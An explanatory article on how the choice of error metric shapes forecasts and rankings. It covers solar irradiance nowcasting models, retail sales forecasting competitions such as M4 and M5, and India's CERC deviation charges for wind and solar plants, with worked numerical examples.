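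| Model, and the error it was trained on | RMSE skill | MAE skill | Ramp score (W/m² per minute) | TDI | TDM | Late part of TDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | 0% | 0% | 28.9 | 7.8% | 0.79 | 7.0% |
| CNN, absolute | 18.1% | 6.7% | 20.7 | 9.4% | 0.48 | 7.0% |
| CNN, squared | 18.1% | −3.7% | 20.2 | 10.5% | 0.34 | 7.0% |
| LSTM, absolute | 17.6% | 10.0% | 21.1 | 9.4% | 0.49 | 7.0% |
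| LSTM, squared | 19.2% | 3.1% | 20.2 | 10.0% | 0.34 | 6.7% |
| 3D-CNN, absolute | 17.9% | 10.4% | 21.6 | 9.1% | 0.61 | 7.3% |
| 3D-CNN, squared | 19.7% | 5.8% | 19.6 | 9.4% | 0.49 | 7.0% |
| ConvLSTM, absolute | 18.7% | 9.4% | 20.9 | 8.9% | 0.59 | 7.1% |
| ConvLSTM, squared | 20.4% | 6.2% | 20.2 | 9.8% | 0.64 | 8.0% |

The ranking changes with almost every metric. ConvLSTM trained on squared error has the best RMSE, but its forecasts lag the most. One version of the 3D-CNN has the best MAE and the other has the best ramp score, while persistence has the lowest TDI.

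Every network has a lower TDM than persistence, mainly because it has more early distortion. The late part of the distortion is close to 7 percent for persistence and for nearly every network, so the lower TDM is little evidence that the networks anticipate anything. TDM is also imprecise. Persistence is ten minutes late by construction, yet its TDM is 0.79 instead of 1. Smooth curves have fewer features to match, which may add more false early distortion.

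The ramp score has a more basic problem, which is that it also counts timing errors twice. In the ten-reading example, the flat line scores 67 W/m² per minute, and a forecast with the correct drop two minutes early scores 133. The networks' ramp scores are 25 to 32 percent better than that of persistence, but smoothing alone could produce that improvement. A forecast with no ramps could score as low as half the persistence value, or 14.5, so it might beat every network in the table. The benchmark's text also reports significantly better ramp scores for the three networks that model time, but the plain CNN's are just as good.

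Lateness isn't inevitable, however. *ECLIPSE* (2021) presents a network that also learns to predict how the cloud cover will develop. Of the models compared, it had the lowest TDI at every horizon and the lowest late part, and it led on RMSE skill up to ten minutes ahead. Its TDI still rose from 9.2 to 11.9 percent as the horizon lengthened, perhaps because the photographs may not yet show the clouds that will matter in half an hour.

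### Adding satellite images

Satellite images can show those distant clouds. In *Omnivision forecasting*, Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2022) fed both satellite images and sky photographs to a version of the ECLIPSE network, again at SIRTA, and forecast 10 to 60 minutes ahead. The satellite images helped from about 25 minutes onward. When the network also received past irradiance, adding satellite images lowered the 60-minute RMSE from 136.3 to 131.5 W/m² but raised the 10-minute RMSE from 110.2 to 115.6 W/m².

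To examine sudden changes, the 2022 study reports the error that only 5 percent of forecasts exceed. This measure ranks the models mostly as RMSE does. Satellite images lowered this error from 311 to 296 W/m² for forecasts 60 minutes ahead, but raised it from 251 to 270 W/m² for forecasts 10 minutes ahead. A model can also reduce its largest errors by always forecasting a middling value, so a lower result doesn't show that the model anticipates sudden changes.

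Scores for different kinds of weather are more informative. At ten minutes, the model with sky photographs and past irradiance has an overall RMSE skill of 24 percent. Its skill is 28 percent on five days of broken cloud, 4 percent on five overcast days and −84 percent on five clear days. The clear-day difference is small in absolute terms, with an RMSE of 24 W/m² against about 13 for persistence. Nearly all the benefit comes from broken cloud, where smoothing the forecast also improves the score most. On one such day, the 60-minute forecasts stayed within a range of 200 W/m² while the measured irradiance varied by 800. On an overcast day, the model using sky photographs alone forecast two bright spells about an hour late, as persistence did.

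When Paletta and colleagues had the 2022 model forecast a whole distribution, the median remained just as smooth. It stayed within a range of 150 W/m² on a day of broken cloud and fell by a similar amount during a steady decline on a clear day. But the range from the 5 percent to the 95 percent quantile, which a point forecast leaves out, was about 700 W/m² wide on the cloudy day and 100 W/m² on the clear day.

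### Counting the ramps a model catches

Another approach is to count how many of the observed ramps the model predicted. The share of observed ramps it caught is its recall, and the share of its predicted ramps that were right is its precision. *SolarBench* (Nie, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested three image models at 11 sites on five continents, 10 to 120 minutes ahead. It counted a ramp as caught only if the forecast got the direction right and came within 30 percent of the ramp's size. The models' median RMSE skill was about 10 to 20 percent, but they often caught fewer than 5 percent of the ramps.

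Persistence most often had the highest recall. It repeats every recent swing in irradiance, so on a day with many clouds a repeated swing sometimes coincides with a new one, even though the method can't predict clouds. Recall doesn't count the false alarms that occur when the swings don't coincide.

In *FarSky*, Fabel, Nouri and colleagues (2026) report both recall and precision. FarSky is a generative model that starts from random noise and produces several possible versions of the next half hour of sky, each with its own irradiance curve. Fabel and colleagues generated four per forecast. They defined a ramp as a change of more than 0.14 in the clear-sky index and allowed a timing error of three minutes either way, so that a slightly mistimed ramp does not count as both a miss and a false alarm.

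The table compares FarSky with three other models, using averages over the first 15 minutes on 28 test days in southern Spain. FAR generates sky images the same way as FarSky but uses a separately trained network to estimate irradiance from them. E2E-TF forecasts irradiance directly and was trained on squared error. SkyGPT is an older generative model.

| Model | RMSE (W/m²) | MAE (W/m²) | RMSE skill | Ramp precision | Ramp recall | Share of cases classified correctly |
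|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarSky | 50.0 | 25.8 | 32% | 49% | 84% | 88.7% |
| FAR | 69.7 | 49.1 | −1% | 45% | 86% | 86.9% |
| E2E-TF | 57.7 | 32.1 | 21% | 34% | 0.2% | 89.1% |
| SkyGPT | 86.8 | 63.4 | −29% | 30% | 54% | 70.7% |

E2E-TF has the second-best RMSE but detects only one ramp in 500. It classifies the most cases correctly because about 89 percent of cases contain no ramp and it almost never forecasts one. FAR has almost the same ramp results as FarSky but no skill on RMSE, largely because its irradiance forecasts are too low by 35 W/m² on average. A constant bias has little effect on the changes in irradiance that define a ramp.

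FarSky leads on RMSE and catches most ramps, but these results come from different forecasts, so they don't show that it resolved the conflict. Its RMSE is calculated from the average of the four curves, which smooths out some of the swings. For ramps, Fabel and colleagues examined the four curves separately and counted a ramp as forecast if at least one curve contained it. This gave FarSky four chances to catch each ramp, while E2E-TF had one. If the four curves were independent, each would need to catch only about 37 percent of the ramps to reach a joint recall of 84 percent. A recall of 37 percent would still be far better than E2E-TF's, though half of FarSky's alarms are false.

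### What variability costs in RMSE

The cost of using one realistic curve as a point forecast follows from the variance. Suppose the true distribution of irradiance at some moment has variance $\sigma^2$, and a perfect generative model draws its curves independently from that distribution. The expected squared errors are then

$$\text{true mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{average of } M \text{ curves: } \left(1+\tfrac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2 \qquad \text{one curve: } 2\sigma^2 .$$

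Even with a perfect model, a single curve has an RMSE 41 percent above that of the true mean and 26 percent above that of the average of four curves. By that estimate, a single FarSky curve would have an RMSE of about 63 W/m², worse than E2E-TF's 57.7. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because FarSky's curves differ too little from one another.

*Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* measured this increase in error directly. Its model generates future sky images and irradiance together, up to 16 minutes ahead. On SIRTA data again, a single curve has an RMSE of 134.6 W/m², worse than the 127.4 of smart persistence, while the average of ten curves has 104.1. The single curve's RMSE is 29 percent higher than the average's, close to the 35 percent that the formula gives for ten curves.

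SUNSET, an ordinary network that issues one number, has an RMSE of 97.6 W/m², lower than even the average of ten. Part of its lead comes from past irradiance measurements, which the generative model did not receive. Adding them lowered the generative model's RMSE by 5 to 7 W/m² in two training runs, but not to SUNSET's level.

The generative model's advantage is in its forecast distribution, which the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares with the outcome. For a single-number forecast, CRPS equals MAE. The generative model's CRPS is 36.9 W/m², against 52.7 for SUNSET. A version of the model that generates no sky images keeps more than half of that lead, so most of the lead comes from issuing a distribution.

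The same study rescored every model on only those forecast windows in which irradiance changed by at least 200 W/m² within two minutes. SUNSET still has the lowest RMSE (216 W/m²) and the generative model the second lowest (226). This is unsurprising, because these windows make up 17 percent of the test but account for 82 percent of SUNSET's squared error. Overall RMSE therefore already depends mostly on sudden changes, and smooth forecasts keep their advantage when only those windows are scored. The restricted score also leaves out false alarms in the quieter windows.

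The spread of the ten curves is more useful as a warning. The model's 90 percent interval averages 87 W/m² wide in quiet windows and 417 W/m² in windows with a ramp, and its width correlates at 0.85 with the size of the largest change. The sun's height may explain some of that correlation, since both quantities are small when the sun is low. The intervals are also too narrow. During ramps they contain only about 60 percent of the observations, so an operator who sized reserves by them would run short far more often than planned.

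### Who should prefer the smooth forecast

A user whose costs are proportional to the average error can reasonably reject these criticisms. *Feature-driven Improvement of Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading* (2019) measures a wind power producer's market losses from forecast errors. If the penalties for producing too much and too little both equal one, the average loss is exactly the MAE. Such a producer gains nothing from a realistic swing at the wrong moment and should choose the forecast with the lowest MAE, however flat it looks. A user whose costs grow with the squared error should likewise prefer SUNSET to any single generated curve.

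This argument holds only if the score uses the same time interval as the bill. In the ten-reading example, the forecast with the early drop would have no error for a user who pays for errors in the 20-minute average, since forecast and observation both average 740 W/m². The flat forecast of 800 W/m² would be off by 60 W/m². But the flat forecast gets the better score at two-minute resolution.

The argument also fails when the user has to act before the cloud arrives. Suppose starting the generator costs $C$ and being caught without it costs $L$. The operator should start it whenever the probability of a ramp exceeds $C/L$. A set of generated curves gives a rough estimate of that probability, which a smooth point forecast and its RMSE do not. Fabel and colleagues' rule of raising the alarm when one curve in four contains a ramp suits an operator for whom a false start costs about a quarter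 as much as a missed ramp, if the curves show ramps about as often as they really occur. The same operator could still use the average of the four curves to estimate how much energy to sell.

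## Retail sales and forecasting competitions

A shop's daily sales of one product can be zero on most days, and unlike the nightly zeros in solar irradiance, these zeros don't come at known times. Suppose a product sells nothing on six days in ten and five units on each of the other four, in no predictable order. Its mean daily sales are 2 and its median is 0. Forecasting 0 every day gives an MAE of 2.0 and an RMSE of 3.16, while forecasting 2 gives an MAE of 2.4 and an RMSE of 2.45.

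The median minimises absolute error, so for a product that sells nothing on most days, a manager who chose forecasting software by MAE would prefer a program that always forecasts zero. The shop would then order none, even though the product would sell about 56 units over four weeks. Such products are common. The University of Nicosia's *M5 competition*, the official page of a 2020 contest on sales at the American retailer Walmart, describes most of the contest's 42,840 series as sporadic.

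### Percentage errors near zero

MAPE is undefined on days when this product has no sales. If the software skips those days, the forecast with the lowest MAPE is 5, which is 2.5 times the mean.

Small sales figures can also distort MAPE. Suppose weekly sales are equally likely to be 1 or 10. A forecast of 5.5, the mean, is off by 450 percent when sales are 1 and by 45 percent when they are 10, so its MAPE is 248 percent. A forecast of 1 has a MAPE of only 45 percent. The lower forecast scores better because a forecast can be too high by any percentage but, unless it is negative, too low by at most 100 percent.

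*A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* warns that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically favors those that predict too little. It proposes using the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome, which treats forecasting double the outcome and forecasting half of it as equally large errors. In the example, the forecast that minimizes the average squared logarithm is the geometric mean, 3.16, which is still well below the arithmetic mean. The logarithm is also undefined for a week without sales.

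Chicco and colleagues compared R-squared with the symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE. As a percentage, sMAPE is

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200\%}{n}\sum_i \frac{|f_i-y_i|}{|f_i|+|y_i|} .$$

Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is not very symmetric. When 100 units sell, a forecast of 50 scores 67 percent and a forecast of 150 scores 40 percent, so the low forecast does worse. On days without sales, every positive forecast scores the maximum of 200 percent, whether it is 0.1 or 100. If the software counts zero divided by zero as zero, a forecast of zero scores 0 on those days and 200 percent on the others, so always forecasting zero gets the best average score for any product that sells nothing on more than half of the days.

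In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) multiplied each competition entry's forecasts by whichever constant between 0 and 2 gave the best score. When they used sMAPE to score forecasts for single products in single stores, the best constant was 0 for every entry, which made all the forecasts identical.

The weighted MAPE, also called WAPE, can be calculated as long as something sells during the test period. On a single series, however, it is only a rescaled MAE, so it also ranks the zero forecast, at 100 percent, ahead of the forecast of 2, at 120 percent.

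### Dividing by past errors

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by something other than sales. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares the forecast's errors with those that a naive forecast, the previous observation, would have made on the $n$ past observations:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t-f_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|} ,$$

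where $h$ is the number of periods forecast. A MASE of 2 means that the errors were about twice as large as those of the naive forecast one step ahead.

Hyndman and Koehler made their case for MASE with three series: one from the earlier M3 competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and monthly sales of a lubricant. Every other measure they compared for use across series gave infinite or undefined values on at least one of these. Percentage errors failed where an observation was zero. Relative errors, which divide each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period, failed wherever two neighbouring observations were equal. MASE divides by the average size of the naive errors over the whole history, so its denominator is zero only if the series never changed. Because MASE has no units, analysts can average it across products that sell in very different quantities.

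Several faults remain after scaling. MASE is still based on absolute error, so it favours the median. If sales on different days are independent, the naive forecast's average error for the product above is 2.4 units. Forecasting zero then has a MASE of 0.83, which is better than the 1.00 for forecasting the mean.

The denominator also comes from the training period. Suppose two products both have an MAE of 3 in the test period, but the naive forecast's mean absolute errors in the training period were 0.1 and 3. Their MASEs are 30 and 1, so the product with steadier past sales almost entirely determines their average. The denominator measures one-step-ahead errors, so a MASE above 1 for forecasts four weeks ahead does not mean that the naive forecast would have done better over those four weeks.

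### How M4 combined two scores

The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 series of many kinds. As University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* explains, the organisers judged point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA) and also displayed sMAPE and MASE separately. The formula is

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right),$$

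where Naive 2 repeats the last observation after adjusting for the season. A method with an sMAPE of 12 percent against 15 for Naive 2, and a MASE of 1.8 against 2.0, has an OWA of 0.85. The organisers averaged each score over all the series before dividing, so a series that Naive 2 happened to forecast perfectly could not make the result infinite.

Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, report that sMAPE and MASE had a correlation of about 0.90 but could still rank methods differently, so the organisers needed a single number for the final order. OWA provides one, but the forecast that minimises its expected value isn't a familiar feature of the predictive distribution. The median minimises the MASE half but generally not the sMAPE half, and the benchmark's scores on the two measures determine how much each half counts.

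### Why M5 squared the errors

For M5, the organisers changed the score. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, define the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) as

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-f_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}} .$$

The organizers explain that on series full of zeros, absolute error would favor forecasts close to zero, whereas the aim was to forecast average sales. They ruled out percentage and relative errors because both can divide by zero or nearly zero. They also calculated the error score's denominator only from each product's first sale onward, since a run of zeros before launch would otherwise shrink the denominator and inflate the score.

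Applied to the product that sells on four days in ten, the scores give these results:

| Daily forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE, zero days skipped | sMAPE | Weighted MAPE | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.16 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.45 | 60% | 154% | 120% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.87 | 0% | 120% | 150% | 1.25 | 1.12 |

Only the two squared scores prefer the mean.

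The organisers had another good reason to want means. Teams submitted forecasts for 30,490 combinations of product and store, and the organisers added these up to forecast sales for departments, stores, states and the whole company, with twelve levels in all. As with insurance claims, means add up but medians usually don't. The medians of ten independent copies of the example product sum to 0, but the median of their total sales is 20. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) argues on these grounds that squared error is the only sensible basis for scoring forecasts that have to add up, unless the distributions are symmetric.

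The final score, WRMSSE, is a weighted sum of the RMSSE values of all 42,840 series. Within each level, a series has a weight proportional to its dollar sales in the last 28 days of the training data, and all levels have the same total weight. The one series for the company's total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. Makridakis and colleagues say they use dollar sales because retailers care most about the series that bring in the most revenue, and they weight the levels equally because the competition did not concern one particular decision.

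M5 followed both of Gneiting's recommendations by announcing the score and making clear that the target was the mean. Taking the square root for each series before averaging is a small flaw, because it pulls the best forecast back toward the median. With a single test day, RMSE would equal the absolute error, for which the median is the best forecast. Over M5's 28 test days, the effect is negligible for the example product, whose best forecast is about 1.98 instead of 2.

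The incentive to forecast below the mean is larger for very slow sellers. If a product has a 1 in 28 chance of selling one unit each day, the expected RMSE over four weeks is 0.147 for a forecast of zero and 0.156 for a forecast of the mean. More than a third of four-week periods contain no sales, so a forecast of zero has no error in those periods. The dollar weights reduce the effect because such products usually bring in little money.

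### First on one score, last on another

In *The Nixtlaverse*, Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the M5 series without tuning them, and the results show how far apart scaled absolute and squared errors can be on these data. They work for Nixtla, which makes forecasting software, and wanted to demonstrate its tools rather than find the best model.

Seasonal naive repeats the sales from a week earlier. AutoETS is a version of exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight. LightGBM combines decision trees, NHITS is a neural network, and Croston's method is a classic way to forecast sporadic demand. MASE and RMSE are averages over all product-store series and three test periods, while the last two columns cover only the final period.

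| Model | MASE | RMSE | WRMSSE | Total forecast / total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS | 0.874 | 1.421 | 1.888 | 0.70 |
| AutoETS | 1.050 | 1.382 | 0.673 | 0.99 |
| Croston | 1.073 | 1.412 | 0.957 | 1.03 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.196 | 1.781 | 0.847 | 0.99 |
| LightGBM | 1.568 | 1.534 | 1.045 | 1.06 |

NHITS has the best MASE by a wide margin and by far the worst WRMSSE. Its forecasts add up to only 70 percent of actual sales. By default it trains on absolute error, which pushes its forecasts toward the median, and for many of these products the median is zero. Sprangers and colleagues note that proving this is the cause would require retraining the network on a different error. They did rule out an unlucky training run and the network's negative forecasts as explanations. Three further training runs gave WRMSSE values no lower than 1.732, and replacing the negative forecasts with zero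 changed the score only from 1.888 to 1.885.

RMSE barely reflects the problem, since NHITS's is less than 3 percent higher than AutoETS's. The bias matters more for total sales, because random errors partly cancel across products and a shared bias doesn't. Forecasting 1.4 instead of 2 for the example product, which is also 70 percent of the right total, raises RMSE by only 3 percent, from 2.45 to 2.52. For the total sales of 1,000 independent products like it, the same mistake raises RMSE from 77 to 605.

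A planner who checked only product-level scores, squared or absolute, could therefore miss a shortfall of almost a third in total sales. The ratio in the last column is a form of bias, and it shows this shortfall more directly than any of the three scores.

### Kolassa's objection and the replies to it

In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on M4, Kolassa (2020) argued, much as Gneiting did, that scoring one set of forecasts by several measures makes little sense because no single number can be best for all of them.

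*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* uses an example of moderately skewed demand, a gamma distribution with mean 2 and variance 2. It gives the best forecast for each measure, from which the expected scores follow:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, best for RMSE | 1.41 | 1.08 | 127% |
| 1.678, best for MAE | 1.45 | 1.05 | 105% |
| 0.693, best for MAPE | 1.93 | 1.39 | 69% |

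The table shows that the objection is much stronger for some pairs of scores than for others. Issuing the median instead of the mean raises RMSE by 3 percent, which a real difference in skill could easily outweigh. Issuing the forecast that is best for MAPE raises RMSE by 36 percent.

Competition entrants adapt their methods to the score. In *The M4 competition*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) say that the winning entry for weekly series succeeded partly because its makers had matched its performance indicator to the competition's error measure. Researchers can give their own models the same advantage by accident. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes comparisons by MAE in which researchers trained their own model on absolute error but its competitors on squared error.

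One reply to Kolassa is that forecasts have many users, whose costs differ. If the example product is a cake that spoils overnight, and a missed sale costs the shop three times as much as an unsold cake, the shop should stock the 75 percent quantile, which is 5. A supplier planning a month's deliveries to many shops needs the mean, 2. Someone who loses the same amount for every unit of error in either direction needs the median, 0.

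Egrioglu and Fildes report that Paul Goodwin, another commentator on M4, wanted to know how well the competition's findings would hold up under other error measures and the costs they imply. Checking this is reasonable, but it doesn't fully address Kolassa's point, because the three users need three different forecasts, not one forecast scored in three ways. A competition could ask for a separate forecast for each score, as Gneiting suggested, or for the whole distribution.

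Continuity with older work is a better argument for reporting sMAPE. Researchers have used the M3 data for two decades, and a method called Theta had an sMAPE of 13.85 percent on the monthly M3 series. Petropoulos, who co-wrote the M4 editorial, recalls celebrating when M4 methods finally beat that figure, a comparison he could not have made without sMAPE. Researchers can report an old metric for this purpose and still choose the winner by a different one.

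Comparing several scores can also help diagnose a fault, as it did for NHITS. Its low MASE and high WRMSSE together suggest forecasts near the median, which neither score would have shown alone. Kolassa's objection doesn't apply to this use, because nobody expects the model to score best on both.

### How often the ranking changes

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), a large empirical study, provides the main evidence that the choice of error measure matters little. It tested whether changing the measure significantly changes the ranking of forecasting methods, and whether training a model on one measure and judging it by another makes the forecasts worse. It compared methods by their average ranks and found "only small discrepancies" between measures, especially between those of the same type (percentage, relative or scaled errors).

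This is plausible for the many series whose mean and median are close, and M4's correlation of 0.90 between sMAPE and MASE supports it. But it doesn't apply to series with mostly zeros, where the median is useless for planning volume. On the M5 data, NHITS ranks first by MASE and last by WRMSSE, although both are scaled metrics. Average ranks also don't show the size of a difference, so a method could have slightly lower error on most products and still forecast the total badly.

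Hewamalage and colleagues compared how different error metrics ranked M5's 50 best entries. The MASE and RMSSE rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.94, or 0.93 when both metrics used dollar weights. The weighted and unweighted RMSSE rankings differed more, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation between the sMAPE ranking and the official WRMSSE ranking was much lower, at 0.49.

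This is only weak evidence that the choice between absolute and squared error is unimportant even for sporadic sales, because all 50 teams had entered a contest scored by WRMSSE and so had good reason to forecast the mean. If nobody submits medians, scoring by absolute error cannot reward them. Comparing models trained on different errors, as Sprangers and colleagues did, is a harder test.

Part of the disagreement between scores is also noise, since two scores can't agree closely if one of them gives unstable rankings. Hewamalage and colleagues repeatedly split the M5 series into random halves and ranked the entries on each half by WRMSSE. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.56 for the top 50 entries and only 0.29 for the top five. The ranking for the first 14 test days had a slightly negative correlation, −0.14, with the ranking for the last 14.

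Much of the instability comes from the heavy weighting of the totals, which lets a few series decide the result. When Hewamalage and colleagues averaged the unweighted RMSSE over all series, the correlation between halves rose to 0.99, but the totals had almost no influence. They suggest MAE in dollars as a reasonable alternative, with a correlation of 0.66 for the top 50. It is easier to interpret than WRMSSE, but it would again favour forecasts of the median, which the organisers had tried to avoid. A repeatable ranking also isn't necessarily useful. At the product-store level, sMAPE ranked the entries with almost perfect consistency, yet setting every forecast to zero would have improved their scores.

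### Averaging over unlike series

Even when the score stays the same, how analysts average it can change the winner. Egrioglu and Fildes rescored M4's ten best methods using the median across series instead of the mean. This put Montero-Manso's team ahead of the official winner, Smyl of Uber, with an OWA of 0.8037 against 0.8048. That difference is tiny, and the published ranks under the two averages have a correlation of 0.93, so the order of the top ten hardly changed.

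Individual methods changed rank more under other summaries. The method ranked tenth by OWA had the lowest sMAPE of the ten on 14 percent of the series, a larger share than any other method except Smyl's. Another rose from ninth to second when Egrioglu and Fildes counted how often each method predicted the right direction of change.

The median is recommended because the scores are heavily skewed across series. But the median ignores how bad the worst failures are, which matters to a company that has to forecast all of its products. Skewness alone therefore doesn't justify discarding the mean.

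Averaging matters just as much for general-purpose models, which forecast series they were never trained on and so tend to be tested on collections of unrelated data. Analysts often divide each model's error by that of a simple baseline and then average the ratios. Suppose model A has ratios of 0.5 and 1.4 on two data sets, and model B has 0.9 on both. B has the lower ordinary average, 0.90 against 0.95, but A has the lower geometric mean, 0.84 against 0.90.

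With the geometric mean, changing the baseline never changes the ranking, because it multiplies every model's result by the same factor. With the ordinary average, a baseline twice as accurate on the second data set would double the ratios there, to 2.8 for A and 1.8 for B, and widen B's lead from 0.05 to 0.30. Neither average measures what the errors would cost someone who used the model on one of the two data sets.

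## Grid rules that charge for forecast errors

Indian wind and solar plants that sell power between states pay for forecast errors under a published formula. Each plant tells the grid operator how much it will deliver in every 15-minute period. This schedule is in effect a point forecast, and any difference from it counts as a deviation. The Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (CERC), the national regulator, set out the formula and the charges in *Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (Deviation Settlement Mechanism and Related Matters) Regulations, 2024* (2024):

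$$\text{deviation} = 100\times\frac{\text{delivered}-\text{scheduled}}{X\%\text{ of available capacity}+(100-X)\%\text{ of schedule}} .$$

Available capacity is the total rating of the turbines or inverters able to run in that period, so it leaves out equipment under repair. CERC sets $X$ by separate order. An $X$ of 100 means dividing by available capacity alone, which was the rule until 31 March 2026, and an $X$ of 0 means dividing by the schedule alone. A positive deviation is a surplus, so the forecast was too low.

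The buyer pays for the scheduled energy at the contract rate, and a separate account settles the difference. Since 1 April 2026, solar plants and wind-solar hybrids have faced these prices, as a share of the contract rate:

| Part of the deviation | Plant receives for surplus | Plant pays for shortfall | Loss per unit, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5% to 10% | 90% | 110% | 10% |
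| Beyond 10% | 0 | 200% | 100% |

The last column compares the result with what the plant would earn at the contract rate on every unit delivered. The plant loses nothing inside the first band. The two limits are 10 and 15 percent for wind plants. Until March 2026, they were 15 and 20 percent for wind and 10 and 15 percent for solar.

### One miss under three denominators

Suppose a 100 MW solar plant schedules 20 MW and delivers 10 MW. The 10 MW error is 10 percent of capacity, 50 percent of the schedule and 100 percent of output. India's rules originally measured the error against capacity and will eventually measure it against the schedule. MAPE measures it against output.

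CERC's order *Determination of value of “X” for computation of the deviation* (31 March 2026) keeps $X$ at 100 for one year and then lowers it in steps. The table applies the solar steps to this one forecast error. Losses are in megawatts valued at the contract rate, and years run from April to March.

| Period | X | Deviation | Loss | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 2026 | – | 10% | 0 | 100% |
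| 2026–27 | 100 | 10% | 0.5 | 95% |
| 2027–28 | 90 | 10.9% | 1.3 | 87% |
| 2028–29 | 75 | 12.5% | 2.4 | 76% |
| 2029–30 | 55 | 15.6% | 3.9 | 61% |
| 2030–31 | 30 | 22.7% | 5.8 | 42% |
| From April 2031 | 0 | 50% | 8.1 | 19% |

The narrower bands that took effect in 2026 cost this plant 5 percent of its revenue for the period, and the change of denominator will eventually cost it another 76 percent. The steps are slightly gentler for wind plants, with $X$ at 95, 85, 65 and 35 in the four middle years.

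The effect is much smaller when the plant is running near capacity. If it schedules 80 MW and delivers 70 MW, the error is again 10 MW, but the charge under the 2031 rule is 2.4 MW instead of 8.1 MW.

### Why CERC changed the denominator

In August 2015, CERC added a capacity-based error formula to the *Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (Deviation Settlement Mechanism and Related Matters) Regulations, 2014* (2014). According to the 2026 order, CERC chose capacity so that the error figure would correspond to the physical effect on the grid and stay valid across seasons.

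The order justifies the change mainly by the growth of renewable generation. Renewable sources supplied a record 51.5 percent of India's electricity generation on 29 July 2025, and at that scale even moderate percentage errors add up to large amounts of power. The grid operator has to balance these errors with reserves, and consumers pay for those reserves if the plants don't. Plants have also had to forecast since 2015, which CERC considers long enough to improve. Tamil Nadu has measured deviations against the schedule since April 2024, and a draft national policy calls for treating renewable and conventional plants alike by 2030.

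These are all good reasons to charge more for deviations, but only equal treatment is a reason to measure them as a percentage of scheduled output instead of capacity, because conventional plants are already charged that way. A 10 MW shortfall needs 10 MW of reserves whether the plant had scheduled 20 MW or 80 MW. Narrower bands based on capacity would also have raised the charge, without making the same shortfall over three times as expensive at low output.

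CERC also cites figures from Karnataka. Wind deviations from schedule exceeded 250 MW more than 60 percent of the time, but only about 26 percent of the time when measured "relative to" available capacity. For solar, the figures were 37 and 2.6 percent. A deviation in megawatts doesn't depend on a denominator, so the 250 MW must stand for some percentage limit that the order doesn't explain. The figures therefore support only the conclusion that the choice of denominator matters a great deal.

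### What the generators said

Generators objected that Indian forecasts are still too coarse to follow individual clouds, and that existing projects had bid for contracts under the old formula. They also criticised the evidence, a simulation by the grid operator Grid-India that covered 16 projects over 41 weeks. CERC replied that the sample ranged from poor forecasters to the best and was large enough to show the effect of the new rules. But it made the first cuts to $X$ smaller than in its original proposal, which would have lowered $X$ by 20 points a year for both wind and solar.

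Several electricity distributors wanted the opposite. Karnataka's transmission company asked for the schedule to be the only denominator from 2027, and Tamil Nadu's distributor argued that a slow transition shifts costs to consumers.

Estimates of the financial damage differ widely. The National Solar Energy Federation of India told CERC that losses could reach 11 percent of revenue for solar and hybrid projects and 48 percent for wind, lowering annual returns by about 5.5 and 24 percentage points. The ratings agency Crisil, reported in Business Standard's *Stricter DSM rules may cut renewable project IRRs* (2026), expects returns to fall by 0.5 to 1 percentage point if plants do nothing in response. Crisil gives the example of a solar project with a shortfall of 5.3 percent, which incurred no charge under the old rules. The new charge is tiny because the plant loses a tenth of the contract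 rate on only the last 0.3 points. Large forecast errors when little generation is scheduled cause most of the damage, so an estimate depends heavily on how common they are.

Plants can reduce the charges by pooling, since one plant's surplus can cancel another's shortfall at the station where their lines meet. Prayas Energy Group, an Indian research organisation, analysed two years of 15-minute data covering over 70 percent of the interstate wind and solar capacity in western and southern India. It found that pooling could cut penalties by 30 to 65 percent, especially at an $X$ of 100, but the benefit shrinks quickly once $X$ falls below 60. Prayas still recommended a faster move to the schedule than the one CERC adopted.

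According to Energetica India's *CERC Brings Future Wind-Solar Sellers Under General Seller Deviation Rules* (2026), CERC has since put future wind and solar plants under the charges for conventional generators, through an amendment in force from 31 August 2026. It applies to projects bid from January 2027 and to others that start operating from January 2029. The renewable energy ministry had urged CERC to keep separate rules because of the financial risk (Ojha, *India's MNRE pushes for separate DSM rules for PV and wind projects*, 2026). Existing plants stay on the schedule in the table, though the March order bars coercive enforcement while the Delhi High Court's interim orders in pending challenges remain in place.

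### China and the 73 percent forecast

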